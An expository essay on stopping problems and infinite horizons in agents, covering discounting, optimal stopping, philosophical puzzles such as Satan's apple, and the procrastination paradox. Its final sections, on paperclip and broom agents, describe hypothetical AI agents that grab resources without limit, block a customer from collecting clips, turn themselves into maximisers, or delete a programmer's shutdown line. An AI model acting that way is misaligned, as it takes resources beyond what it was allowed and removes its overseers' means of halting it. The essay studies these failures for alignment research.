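*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent with a moving horizon waits for ever. The agent counts only the present step and the next one, and it can take a single prize, which is worth 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. It always prefers to wait one more step, so it never takes the prize and receives 0. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.95, the best policy is to wait three steps and take 4/5. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble is rare there, presumably because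 few games have rewards like these.

A way of discounting is time-consistent if the agent never changes its plan merely because time has passed. This is provably the case exactly when the weights the agent uses on a later day are proportional to the ones it originally gave to the days that remain. If the weights depend only on the length of the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice. The weights of days 10 and 11 must have the same ratio today as on day 9, when those days are one and two days away. The same argument applies to any two neighbouring days, so each extra day of delay must shrink the weight by the same factor. People often break this rule. For example, many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day.

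An agent that foresees its own changes of plan can avoid the worst results. Lattimore and Hutter treat its decisions at different times as moves by different players in a game. The example with the growing prize has two stable solutions, and the player who moves first does better under the one in which the agent waits a single step and takes 2/3. An agent therefore postpones for ever only if it is mistaken about what it will do later. A difficulty with the game approach is that the players need some way to agree on one of the solutions.

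A fixed deadline is also time-consistent. If the agent counts every reward up to 31 December and none after that, it plans to sell the kiosk on 31 December and does so when the day comes. But the designer has to know in advance how long the agent should operate.

Hutter instead bases the weights on the agent's age. A reward on day *k* of its life has weight 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The weights from day *k* onwards add up to 1/*k*, and half of that falls within the next *k* days, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter finds this natural, since people aged *k* years seldom plan more than another *k* years ahead.

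On day *k*, keeping the kiosk for ever is worth *r*/*k* and selling it is worth *R*/(*k*(*k* + 1)). Waiting to sell is never better than both of these options, so the agent should keep the kiosk if *r*(*k* + 1) is greater than *R*. With an income of 1 and a price of 20, an agent that acquires the kiosk before day 19 of its life should sell it at once, and one that acquires it on day 20 or later should never sell. Whatever the price, an old enough agent will refuse it. The agent would already have chosen on its first day to keep a kiosk acquired on day 20, so keeping it then isn't a change of mind.

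Some of the theory covers only effective horizons that stay bounded. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which studies an idealised learning agent, extends its results from geometric weights to time-consistent weights that shrink even faster. The results do not cover Hutter's age-based weights, because those make the horizon lengthen.

### Work that never ends

A thermostat has to keep a house warm tomorrow however well it did today, and an electricity grid has to match supply to demand for as long as people use electricity. Neither job is ever complete, so an objective without an end describes them correctly.

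Adding an artificial end to such an objective can do harm. If a grid controller's objective counts no reward after midnight on 31 December, its best policy is to let the batteries run down by then and skip any maintenance that would help only in January. Dewanto and Gallagher give a similar example from basketball, where a shot from beyond the halfway line is a good choice only in the final seconds.

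Average reward suits this type of work. It ignores the start-up period, but that matters little for a grid that will run for decades, and there is no large reward for stopping. Heavy discounting suits it less well. Suppose a monthly maintenance job costs 1 and prevents a loss of 2 thirty days later. At γ = 0.95 per day, preventing the loss is worth only about 0.43 today, so the controller should skip the job. Under average reward, doing the job every month gains 1 a month, so the controller should do it.

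When the rewards stand for the welfare of future generations, Jonsson notes that moral concerns about fairness and sustainability have traditionally ruled out discounting. They have also ruled out average reward, because the suffering of any finite number of generations would not lower it.

Some endless tasks also require endless learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as the class of problems in which the best agents never stop learning. In one of its examples, the environment has a one in a thousand chance at each step of switching to different rules and rewards, and the agent's observations don't reveal which set is in force. Any fixed policy from the family the paper considers will eventually be wrong, so the best agent keeps adapting. The definition doesn't specify how to score performance,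 but this example uses average reward.

Experiments on endless tasks are still fairly rare. Wan and colleagues found only two earlier empirical studies of the specific difficulties these tasks cause in deep reinforcement learning, where the agent's policy is a neural network. They also warn that the finite length of ordinary training runs can hide the effects of a large discount factor. A controller that learns well in short runs with γ close to 1 may therefore have trouble when nobody resets it.

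The reason for an endless objective is that the service should continue indefinitely, but the same controller need not provide it. In the standard model, a controller receives 0 reward for every step after it switches off, even if a successor runs the grid equally well. If the objective counted the grid's performance under any controller, handing over to an equally good successor would not reduce the reward.

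## Is there always a best time to stop?

The kiosk's owner should sell at once or never, because she faces the same choice every morning. Someone selling a house gets a different offer each day, and the best policy is usually to wait for a good one and then stop, even without a deadline. In other problems, waiting one more step is always better than stopping now, so there is no best time to stop.

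### Selling a house

The house seller receives one offer a day and pays a fixed cost *c* for each. We assume that the offers are independent and come from the same known distribution, and that the seller cannot go back to an offer after refusing it.

Let V be the expected return of the best policy before the next offer arrives. A seller who refuses an offer is back at the start, since the money already spent is lost either way, and can expect V from then on. The best rule is therefore to accept the first offer of at least V. To find V, note that the seller pays *c* to see the next offer, X, and then has either X or V, whichever is larger:

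V = E[max(X, V)] − c

Here E stands for the average over all possible offers. Subtracting V from both sides gives

E[max(X − V, 0)] = c.

The left-hand side is the expected excess of the next offer over V, counted as 0 when the offer is below V. At the threshold, the average gain from waiting for one more offer equals the cost of waiting. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of the textbook that describes the house seller, shows that this equation has exactly one solution V for any positive cost.

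Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each costs 0.02. The next offer exceeds V with probability 1 − V, and when it does, the average excess is half of 1 − V. The equation becomes (1 − V)²/2 = 0.02, so V is 0.8. One offer in five is at least that high, so the seller sees five offers on average. The average sale price is 0.9, and five offers cost 0.1, which leaves 0.8, matching V. The rule sets no limit on the wait. About 1% of sellers who follow it will still be waiting after 20 offers, and they should still refuse anything below 0.8.

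The same rule is best if old offers stay open. A seller should wait while the best offer so far is below 0.8 and accept the first offer above 0.8, so they never have a reason to go back to an earlier one.

A best stopping rule is guaranteed to exist under two conditions. First, a person who could see all the future payoffs and pick the highest must have a finite expected payoff. Second, the payoffs for stopping later and later must not stay above the payoff for never stopping. The house seller's problem meets both conditions, because no offer exceeds 1 and the payoffs for later and later sales fall towards minus infinity, which is also the payoff for never selling.

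Stopping can be best even when every further successful step would bring a gain. The textbook's example is a burglar who loses everything if the police catch him. Suppose each burglary succeeds with probability 0.9, and a successful one brings in 1 on average. With savings of *s*, one more burglary followed by retirement is worth 0.9(*s* + 1). This is more than *s* only if *s* is below 9, so the burglar should retire once he has saved 9. The kiosk's owner has no such reason to stop, because closure would end the income but leave past earnings untouched.

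A best rule may also allow for never stopping. The owner of a share option with no expiry date can buy the share at a fixed price whenever she likes and resell it at the market price. If the market price starts at the fixed price and tends to fall, the best rule is to wait until the gain reaches the average value of the price's highest ever rise above its starting point. If the price never gets that high, the owner waits for ever and receives nothing. She has still followed the best rule, because leaving the option unused costs her nothing further.

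### Looking one step ahead

The burglar can work out when to retire by comparing only two plans, retiring now and retiring after one more burglary. This is the one-stage look-ahead rule, under which an agent stops as soon as the payoff for stopping is at least as high as the expected payoff for taking one more step and then stopping.

Suppose a best rule exists and the agent compares stopping now with waiting one more step. If waiting is better, the agent should continue, since it has found a plan that beats stopping. If stopping is better, a longer wait might still be better than either. For the house seller who loses refused offers, one more offer is worth 0.5 on average and costs 0.02, so a seller who looks only one step ahead accepts anything above 0.48. That yields about 0.70 on average, compared with 0.80 under the best rule.

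The look-ahead rule gives the right answer if old offers stay open. When the best offer so far is *m*, another day improves it by (1 − *m*)²/2 on average, which falls to the cost of 0.02 when *m* is 0.8. The rule works here because the best offer so far can never go down. Once the expected gain from another day is no more than the cost, that remains true on every later day, whatever offers arrive. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, the textbook's next chapter, calls problems with this property "monotone" and proves that the look-ahead rule is optimal for them if there is a deadline.

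The proof works backwards from the deadline. One step before the deadline, only one step remains, so comparing stopping now with stopping at the next step gives the right answer. If this comparison favours stopping at some earlier step, then in a monotone problem it also favours stopping at every later step. The agent would therefore stop at the next step if it continued, so it only needs to compare stopping now with stopping then.

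Without a deadline, the proof needs a further condition. As the deadline moves later, the best expected payoff under it must approach the best expected payoff with no deadline. The chapter gives an example where this condition fails. Suppose a debt starts at 1, and each day a coin toss either doubles it or reduces it to zero for that day, letting the debtor settle it for nothing. The creditor also gives a tiny fixed discount for settling while there is still something to pay. Waiting one day gives an even chance of owing twice as much or nothing, so the expected payment is the same except that the debtor may lose the discount. A debtor who looks only one day ahead would therefore pay at once. But the coin is certain to come up in the debtor's favour eventually, and a debtor who waits for that pays nothing. With any deadline, however distant, paying at once is the best policy.

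Looking two steps ahead may not be enough either. In one statistical problem in the chapter, a researcher pays for each observation and wants an accurate estimate of an average. If the researcher looks only one or two observations ahead, collecting data doesn't seem worthwhile. But the researcher does better to collect one observation and then decide whether to collect 40 more.

### When waiting is always better

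If no best stopping rule exists, the look-ahead rule can be the worst of all. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* refers to two examples in which continuing looks better at every step, so an agent that follows the rule never stops and receives nothing.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives a simple problem of this type. At each step an agent can act or wait. Only its first action earns a reward, which is 1 − 1/*t* at step *t*. First acting at step 2 earns 0.5, at step 10 earns 0.9 and at step 100 earns 0.99. Because there is no discounting, acting one step later is always better, but an agent that always waits earns 0.

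The agent with a moving horizon also put off taking a growing prize for ever, but it did so because its discounting kept changing its plans. In the present problem, the agent's ranking of stopping times stays the same, and the difficulty is that no stopping time ranks highest.

Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous. A utility function, such as the return, assigns a single number to each possible history of a run. It is continuous if any two histories that agree for long enough have almost the same utility.

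Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists when there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. There is always a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the highest level that any policy can approach. Infinitely many of these policies must agree on the first step, infinitely many of those must also agree on the second, and so on. The choices they agree on form a complete policy. By continuity, its expected utility equals the level that the sequence approaches, so it is optimal.

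The same construction fails for the agent that earns 1 − 1/*t*. Its policies improve in the order "act at step 1", "act at step 2", "act at step 3" and so on. All but the first have the agent wait at step 1, all but the first two have it wait at step 2, and so on, so the policy built from what they agree on is "always wait". The utilities in the series approach 1, but the utility of always waiting is 0. A history in which the agent waits for ever and one in which it acts at step 1,000,000 are identical for the first 999,999 steps, yet their utilities differ by almost 1, so the utility function isn't continuous.

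The second condition for a best stopping rule fails for the same reason, since the payoffs for stopping later and later approach 1, while never stopping yields 0. Discounting fixes the problem, as it did for the growing prize, because it makes late actions worth almost nothing.

Without discounting, the agent can still do almost as well as possible. The least upper bound is the smallest number that no stopping rule's expected return exceeds, and a rule is nearly optimal if its expected return is within a small amount, ε, of that bound. In this problem the bound is 1, so acting at step 100 is nearly optimal for ε = 0.01, and acting at step 1,000 is nearly optimal for ε = 0.001. Whenever the bound is finite, a nearly optimal rule exists for every ε above 0. But someone has to choose ε, and a smaller ε always gives a better result.

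### EverBetter Wine and a bargain with God

EverBetter Wine, which Futility Closet takes from a 1983 article by John Pollock, is a harder case. If the wine's value on day *t* is *t*, the drinker's possible reward has no upper bound, so no stopping rule is nearly optimal. Drinking on day 1,000 is worth a thousandth as much as drinking on day 1,000,000.

Whether discounting helps depends on how fast the wine improves. If its value on day *t* is *t* and γ is 0.95, the best days to drink it are the 19th and 20th. If its value grows by 10% a day, the discounted value still grows by 4.5% a day, so there is again no best day. Discounting guarantees a best policy in the standard theory only because that theory also assumes bounded rewards.

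Someone who never drinks the wine loses only the wine. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a puzzle called "Trumped", in which never stopping is much worse. Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God makes him an offer. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he may spend the next two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory for ever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of his day in Hell, God offers him two further days in Heaven if he spends the next day in Hell too. Trump accepts for the same reason. God repeats the offer every evening and Trump always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

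Let a day in Heaven count as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0. If Trump leaves Hell after *n* deals, he has had *n* days in Hell and will have 2*n* in Heaven, so his total is *n*. Each deal therefore increases the total by 1. If he never leaves, he receives −1 every day for ever.

If Trump discounted the future, he would have a best time to stop. Once he has earned 2*n* days in Heaven, he gains from another deal only if γ²ⁿ(1 + γ + γ²) is greater than 2. The left side shrinks with each deal, so the problem is monotone and he needs to look only one deal ahead. At γ = 0.95, he should accept four deals and then take his eight days in Heaven. At γ = 0.99, he should accept 20 deals.

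Arntzenius and his co-authors give another puzzle with the same structure. A bank makes a customer infinitely many offers between noon and one o'clock, at shorter and shorter intervals. Each time, he can receive ten numbered roubles if he then burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds, which leaves him nine roubles richer. If he stops after 100 offers, he has 900 roubles. If he accepts them all, he has none at one o'clock, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on for every rouble he received.

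Arntzenius and colleagues trace both disasters to the same mistake. When Trump considers an offer, he ignores which later offers he will accept. If he will accept every one, he will never leave Hell, so two more days in Heaven are worth nothing to him. What he ought to do depends on facts that the puzzle omits, such as whether God would make another offer after a refusal.

To find out whether anything else is wrong, they construct a puzzle in which nobody makes this mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she should take the first piece whatever she does about the others, since one extra piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same reasoning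 applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and God expels her.

If Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, Satan's argument wrongly assumes that there is a best plan. With finitely many plans to choose from, one of them must be best, and if taking a certain piece improves every plan that leaves it out, the best plan must include that piece. But Eve has infinitely many plans, and for each one there is a better one. So even though she would do better to add any given piece, it doesn't follow that she should take them all.

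### Binding oneself in advance

If Eve decides about the pieces one after another, she can stay in the garden by binding herself at the start. For example, she might arrange things so that she takes the first million pieces and cannot take any more. The owner of the wine could similarly give the bottle to a friend with firm instructions to open it on a certain date.

Merely intending to stop would not be enough. After a million pieces, Eve would still gain from taking one more, so she would have good reason to abandon her plan. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve cannot bind herself and is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, she is rationally required to take each piece. God then expels her even though none of her choices was irrational.

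They make this more plausible by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers, each of whom sits in a separate cubicle and decides about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do. If the advisers take finitely many pieces, his piece does no harm, and if they take infinitely many, refusing it does not save Eve. He should therefore recommend taking it, and so should the others.

Binding must also be extremely reliable, as the philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out. Suppose that after Eve commits herself, she still has an independent one in ten million chance of taking each later piece. With infinitely many pieces left, she will take infinitely many of them with probability 1. In problems where stopping is final, small errors have the opposite effect. If the owner of the wine intends to wait for ever but has a one in ten million chance each day of opening the bottle by accident, the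 wine will almost certainly get drunk eventually.

Even perfect binding doesn't determine when to stop. Eve could have committed herself to two million pieces instead of one million, and the owner of the wine could have chosen a later date. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) criticise the related idea of resolute choice, where an agent settles on a plan and sticks to it even after it starts to look bad. They think this amounts to giving up, because decision theory would then guide the agent in only one special decision.

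### Good enough, bounded utility and whole plans

Another reply is that an agent should settle for a good enough result. Arntzenius and colleagues consider someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. They recommend picking a very large number of years if longer lives are always better but their value never exceeds some limit, since the value of such a life is close to that limit. This is the same advice as choosing a nearly optimal stopping rule. If every extra year is worth as much as the last, the value has no limit to come close to, so any standard of "good enough" is arbitrary. The agent can then only rank the options, with two years better than one and three better still. In the same way, the agent can rule out never drinking the wine, but cannot use the ranking to choose a date.

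An upper limit on utility, which some decision theorists would require to avoid these puzzles, does not guarantee a best time to stop. The agent that earns 1 − 1/*t* can never earn more than 1, but it has no best time to act. Eve's preferences don't need unlimited utilities either, since there is only one apple. A limit ensures that nearly optimal rules exist, but guaranteeing an optimal rule requires a further condition, such as continuity. Arntzenius and colleagues also think it ad hoc to ban unlimited utilities merely because they cause trouble, and would accept such a ban only as a last resort.

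In the wine problem, an agent that makes each decision by looking one step ahead will end up always waiting. An agent that compares complete policies, as reinforcement learning does when it ranks them by expected return, has no reason to adopt "always wait". But comparing complete policies doesn't produce a best one where none exists.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject standards of rationality that apply only to a whole sequence of choices. They argue that people face individual decisions at particular times, and that a standard under which no single decision is faulty cannot motivate anyone to decide differently. On this view, if each of Trump's decisions were rational, the sequence as a whole could not be criticised as irrational.

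Russell and Isaacs think this overlooks a distinction. If every available plan is worse than some other plan, choosing one doesn't seem especially blameworthy. It is worse to choose a plan when an alternative would certainly have turned out better and nothing else would certainly have beaten that alternative. Their example is Lin, who owns a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The average prize is infinite, so Lin values her ticket more than any finite sum of money.

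A stranger offers Lin $100 to swap her ticket for another of the same kind, which depends on a different coin. She pays $50 for the journey, but on arrival she learns that the stranger's coin has already been tossed and that his ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket now seems better than the $116 she would get by swapping, so she goes home without doing so. She would have done the same whatever his ticket had turned out to be worth. Making the journey is therefore certain to leave her $50 worse off than staying at home, which was a perfectly good option. The owner of the wine has no option like that, because opening the bottle on any given day is worse than waiting one more day.

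### A jump at infinity

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) identify a feature shared by puzzles like Satan's apple, which they call "discontinuity at infinity". In each puzzle, a series of apparently justified choices leads towards a limit. The utilities of these choices rise towards one level, but the utility of the choice at the limit is far lower. Eve's plans of taking one piece, two pieces, three pieces and so on get better and better, but they converge on taking every piece, which is far worse.

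Eve therefore resembles someone with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A standard argument that circular preferences are irrational is the money pump. Such a person will pay a little each time to swap an option for one they prefer, and will end up with the original option and less money. Bartha and colleagues argue that agents in their examples can be exploited in the same way, although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences.

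The agent that earns 1 − 1/*t* shows how this could work. It starts with a plan to act at step 1, which is worth 0. A trader offers to move the plan to step 2, then to step 3 and so on, each time charging half of what the agent gains. The agent should accept every offer. If the trader makes all the offers before the first step, at shorter and shorter intervals, the agent ends up with a plan never to act, which is worth 0, and has paid 0.5 in fees.

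One possible way out is to model Eve's deliberation as a process. She begins with some probability of taking each piece and calculates whether taking or refusing it would be better, given what she will probably do later. She then shifts the probability towards the better option and repeats the calculation. Bartha and colleagues prove that this process can settle only where each probability is 0 or 1. It can settle on any such pattern, including the one in which she is certain to take all the pieces, so Eve can't work out where to stop from this result alone.

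They conclude that if proposals such as binding and this kind of deliberation fail, money pump arguments are invalid. Being open to endless exploitation would then not prove that an agent's preferences are irrational.

### Trusting a later self to press the button

An agent can also put off a task for ever when waiting brings no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem, the procrastination paradox, in a 2013 note. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) cites the note and gives a version in which an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program.

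The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later anyway. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so waiting does no harm. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

Unlike the wine problem, this one has a best policy. Pressing the button at any step achieves everything the agent wants, and an agent that compared complete policies would see that never pressing it achieves nothing. The agent fails because it trusts its later self to reason correctly, and that later self relies on the same kind of trust.

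Fallenstein and Soares study this trust in agents that act on mathematical proof. Such an agent has a safe default action, here pressing the button, and takes a different action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To justify waiting, it has to show that its later self will do at least as well as the default. It could easily show this if it had an axiom stating that anything its later self proves is true.

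But if both selves use the same proof system, the axiom implies that the system can prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a system this strong can do that only if it is inconsistent, in which case it can prove anything, including that waiting is harmless. Löb's theorem, a related result, leads to the same problem.

Without the axiom, an agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. Its lack of trust in a successor that reasons as it does prevents endless delay, but it also means the agent cannot justify obviously safe changes to its own program if they leave later decisions to such a successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

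In the first of two partial solutions, each successor uses a slightly weaker proof system than its predecessor, so the predecessor can trust it. An agent that starts seven levels up can hand over seven times. The agent at the lowest level can't justify handing over again, so it has to press the button. This limit prevents endless delay, but it also rules out further useful changes to the program.

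The second solution has no such limit. It uses an infinite series of systems that prove only true statements. Each system can trust the next about claims that something checkable holds at every step, for example that the agent has not destroyed the world by step 1, by step 2 and so on. "The button will get pressed eventually" does not have this form, but Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of discounted returns can be put into it under suitable conditions. Discounting limits how much everything after a given step can change the return, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the step gets later. The agent can therefore compare two plans by checking longer and longer finite stretches. The same property gave the agent with the growing reward a best time to act.

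The paradox also arises in systems that don't rely on formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares note that it appears in almost the same form in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, constructs another version. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent in a series asks the oracle whether a later agent will press the button, and must press the button itself unless the probability is 1. The oracle can consistently give a probability of 1 every time, even if no agent ever presses the button, because each answer only has to agree with the next one.

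A comment on the post compares this with a mathematical induction that lacks a first case. Each agent's belief rests on a belief about its successor, but the chain never reaches an agent that presses the button. If the chain had to end, as it would in a finite universe, the last agent would have nobody left to rely on and would press it. Agents may still prefer to delay when they have a deadline. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith) studies agents that share a task with a fixed number of steps, in which each agent would rather leave the work to others. The agents tend to put the work off, but if the task takes three actions, they cannot wait beyond the third-last step and still finish it.

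Another commenter finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because many methods of reasoning fail in infinite situations and such situations seem unlikely to arise. Participants also discuss whether the agent's utility function should be continuous, as it is with discounting. If it is, a wonderful civilisation that lasts long enough and then dies out is almost as good as one that exists indefinitely. One participant is unsure and asks whether any length of time would be long enough.

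## Does a goal that can be completed bring the agent to a halt?

The owner of the EverBetter Wine has no best day to open it because a later day is always better. An obvious remedy is to set a goal with a fixed amount. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips has no use for a thirty-third, so it should have nothing left to do once it has made 32.

### Thirty-two paperclips and a full cauldron

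The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an agent may keep going after it has completed its goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he imagined an agent that maximises expected utility and has just made the 32 paperclips its goal requires. It can't be certain that it has succeeded, since it may have miscounted or one of the clips may not meet the specification. It can therefore use spare resources to test the clips repeatedly and correct any mistake. Each test helps less than the one before, but as long as no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests. In *Superintelligence* (2014), where the goal is a million paperclips, Bostrom adds that the agent may have hallucinated making them or have false memories, so the probability it assigns to failure never quite reaches zero.

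Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. In Yudkowsky's (2016) lecture slides, *AI Alignment*, a robot doing this job has a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so it prefers a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron to a 99.9% chance. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, points out that the broom keeps fetching water even with this seemingly modest goal, which doesn't award a point for every bucket. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The utility can't exceed 1, but the broom can always make getting it slightly more probable.

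The broom would have a reason to stop if its objective included other things that people care about. Yudkowsky's list for a human includes −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000 for somebody's death. If another trip raises the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%, it adds 0.0009 to expected utility. With the penalty for flooding, that trip is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of a flood by less than 9 in 100,000.

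### When checking has a price

Bostrom's argument applies only if carrying on has "no relevant cost" to the agent. Suppose success is worth 1 and the first batch of clips is sure to contain a fault, so the agent starts with a probability of 1 that the goal is unmet. Each check, including any repair, halves that probability.

| Checks before stopping | Remaining doubt | Expected return if checks are free | Expected return if each costs 0.001 |
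|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.96875 | 0.96375 |
| 8 | 0.00391 | 0.99609 | 0.98809 |
| 9 | 0.00195 | 0.99805 | 0.98905 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.99902 | 0.98902 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.98000 |

If checks carry no penalty, another one always helps. With a penalty of 0.001 per check, the agent should stop after nine, because the tenth would reduce its doubt by only 0.00098. Even if the penalty is only a millionth of the goal's value, the agent should stop after 19.

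This depends on the agent's doubt falling quickly. If it fell to 1/2 after one check, 1/3 after two, 1/4 after three and so on, the agent should make 31 checks if each lowers its reward by 0.001, and 999 if each lowers it by 0.000001. The agent still has a best time to stop, but it may be far off.

The agent's own objective also has to include the cost of checking. If the owner pays for the electricity and the objective ignores the bill, that cost gives the agent no reason to stop checking. An agent that can acquire better equipment may also reduce the cost of each check, making more checks worthwhile. One reader of *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post about Bostrom's example, therefore suggests charging the agent for the resources it uses and for those used by any other agents that act on its behalf.

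When checks are free, the best policy depends on what the agent is rewarded for. If the reward depends only on whether the clips are sound, never stopping is optimal, unlike in the wine problem. Checking for ever has an expected return of 1, and any policy that stops after finitely many checks has a lower one. Never stopping is still optimal with discounting, because a late repair is worth less but still more than nothing. If the agent is rewarded only when it hands over the clips, never stopping earns 0, and without discounting there is no best time to stop. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per check, the best policy is to hand them over after six checks.

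Doubt gives the agent a reason to continue only if some action could reduce it. A reader of *A Little Puzzle about Termination* argues that after a few photographs of the clips, the agent's main uncertainty would be whether they are what the user meant. More photographs wouldn't settle that, so any decent program would ask the user. Another reader replies that an agent seeking maximum confidence would ask and then look for something else to check. Both can be right, because the user's answer may remove most of the doubt, but the agent can still be unsure whether it heard correctly, unless its objective is complete once the user gives a verdict.

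A real program may also stop gaining from checks because it stores numbers with limited precision. In the usual 64-bit format, 1 minus the remaining doubt rounds to exactly 1 after 54 halvings. The program then calculates the same value for checking again and for stopping, so its rule for breaking ties determines which it does.

### Making it true once or keeping it true

"Make sure there are 32 paperclips in the box" could mean that the box must contain 32 clips at some point, or that it must contain them from now on. Yudkowsky's formula for the cauldron has the same ambiguity because it doesn't specify when the cauldron must be full.

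If the goal is to achieve the result once, the agent has no reason to protect it afterwards. If somebody steals the paperclips the next day, the agent will still have made them. Its only remaining reason to act is doubt about whether it made them.

If the goal is to keep the result true, an agent has a reason to stand guard even when it is certain that the result is true now. Suppose the broom receives a reward of 1 for each day that the cauldron is full, with γ = 0.99, and an unguarded cauldron has a 1% chance each night of being tipped over for good. Leaving it unguarded is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, while guarding it for ever is worth 100 before subtracting any penalty for guarding. The broom should therefore stand guard for ever if the daily penalty is less than about half of the daily reward. With no penalty, it should do so even if the nightly risk were only one in a million.

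Rewarding an agent for every day its goal stays met may be just what the owner of a cauldron that has to stay full wants. It is a mistake for an order of paperclips, because the customer intends to take them away. An agent that earns a reward for every day the clips are in the box has a reason to stop the customer from collecting them.

### Settling for good enough

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, discusses how to request ten paperclips without also requesting that the universe be used to make success slightly more likely. One proposal is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that reaches a set level instead of looking for the best one.

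Suppose the agent with free checks accepts any plan with an expected return of at least 0.99. It may stop after seven checks, which gives 0.992, but it may also stop after 70 or never stop, because those plans meet the threshold too. Satisficing therefore allows the agent to stop but doesn't require it to. To make the agent stop, the designer has to add a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, such as a preference for doing nothing.

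The result also depends on which quantity has to reach the set level. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) applies the level to expected utility. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the level is 9, the level is met once the agent is 90% sure that it has made ten. But a reader of the post points out that a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten, which also meets the level, so the agent could accept that gamble and almost certainly end up with nothing. The reader would instead count no more than nine clips in any outcome, which makes the gamble nearly worthless. However, an agent that maximises this capped number is a maximiser with a bounded utility, and checks that don't lower its utility give it the same reason to go on counting as before.

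Armstrong's main argument concerns agents that can change their own programs. A maximiser can expect at least as much utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. So if a satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its target level of utility, it can also accept a plan to turn itself into a maximiser and leave the work to its new self. Because rewriting itself may be easier, Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

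This shows that the change is acceptable to a satisficer, not that the satisficer will make it. A reader gave an example in which the change is necessary. Sally, whose level is 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and could expect 9 overall, so she can reach her level only by becoming a maximiser.

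Another reader points out that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she chose a complete policy before the toss and then followed it. "Refuse the 9" would be part of the only policy that reaches her level. Armstrong accepts this but takes it as further support for his claim, since such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser in many situations. But the objection narrows the claim, because if several policies reach the level, a satisficer that chooses among complete policies can still pick one that stops early.

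Other readers ask why an agent that has already reached its level would change anything. Armstrong replies that if staying as it is were always enough, the agent would never get anything done, and that an agent still below its level may reach it by becoming a maximiser. One reader would put the cut-off inside the utility function, so that the agent gains nothing above it and has no reason to become a maximiser. Armstrong answers that such an agent is already a maximiser, and the two agree that the rest of their dispute is about definitions.

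A satisficer may also switch itself off once it reaches its target level, while a helper it built carries on. One reader suggests that building a helper that gathers resources without limit is often a simple way to reach that level. Soares has a similar worry about the parts of a single system. For example, a program with a limited overall task may contain a process that tries to optimise memory use, and that process may have no natural end.

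A programmer could take the choice away from the agent by adding a line of code that ends the program once its estimated probability of success passes 99%. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers the worry that the agent could never be sure it was 99% sure. It doesn't have to be, because the line takes effect when the number passes 0.99, whatever the agent believes about that number. This works for a program that can't alter its own code, but an agent that can, and that still maximises the probability of success, has a reason to delete the line.

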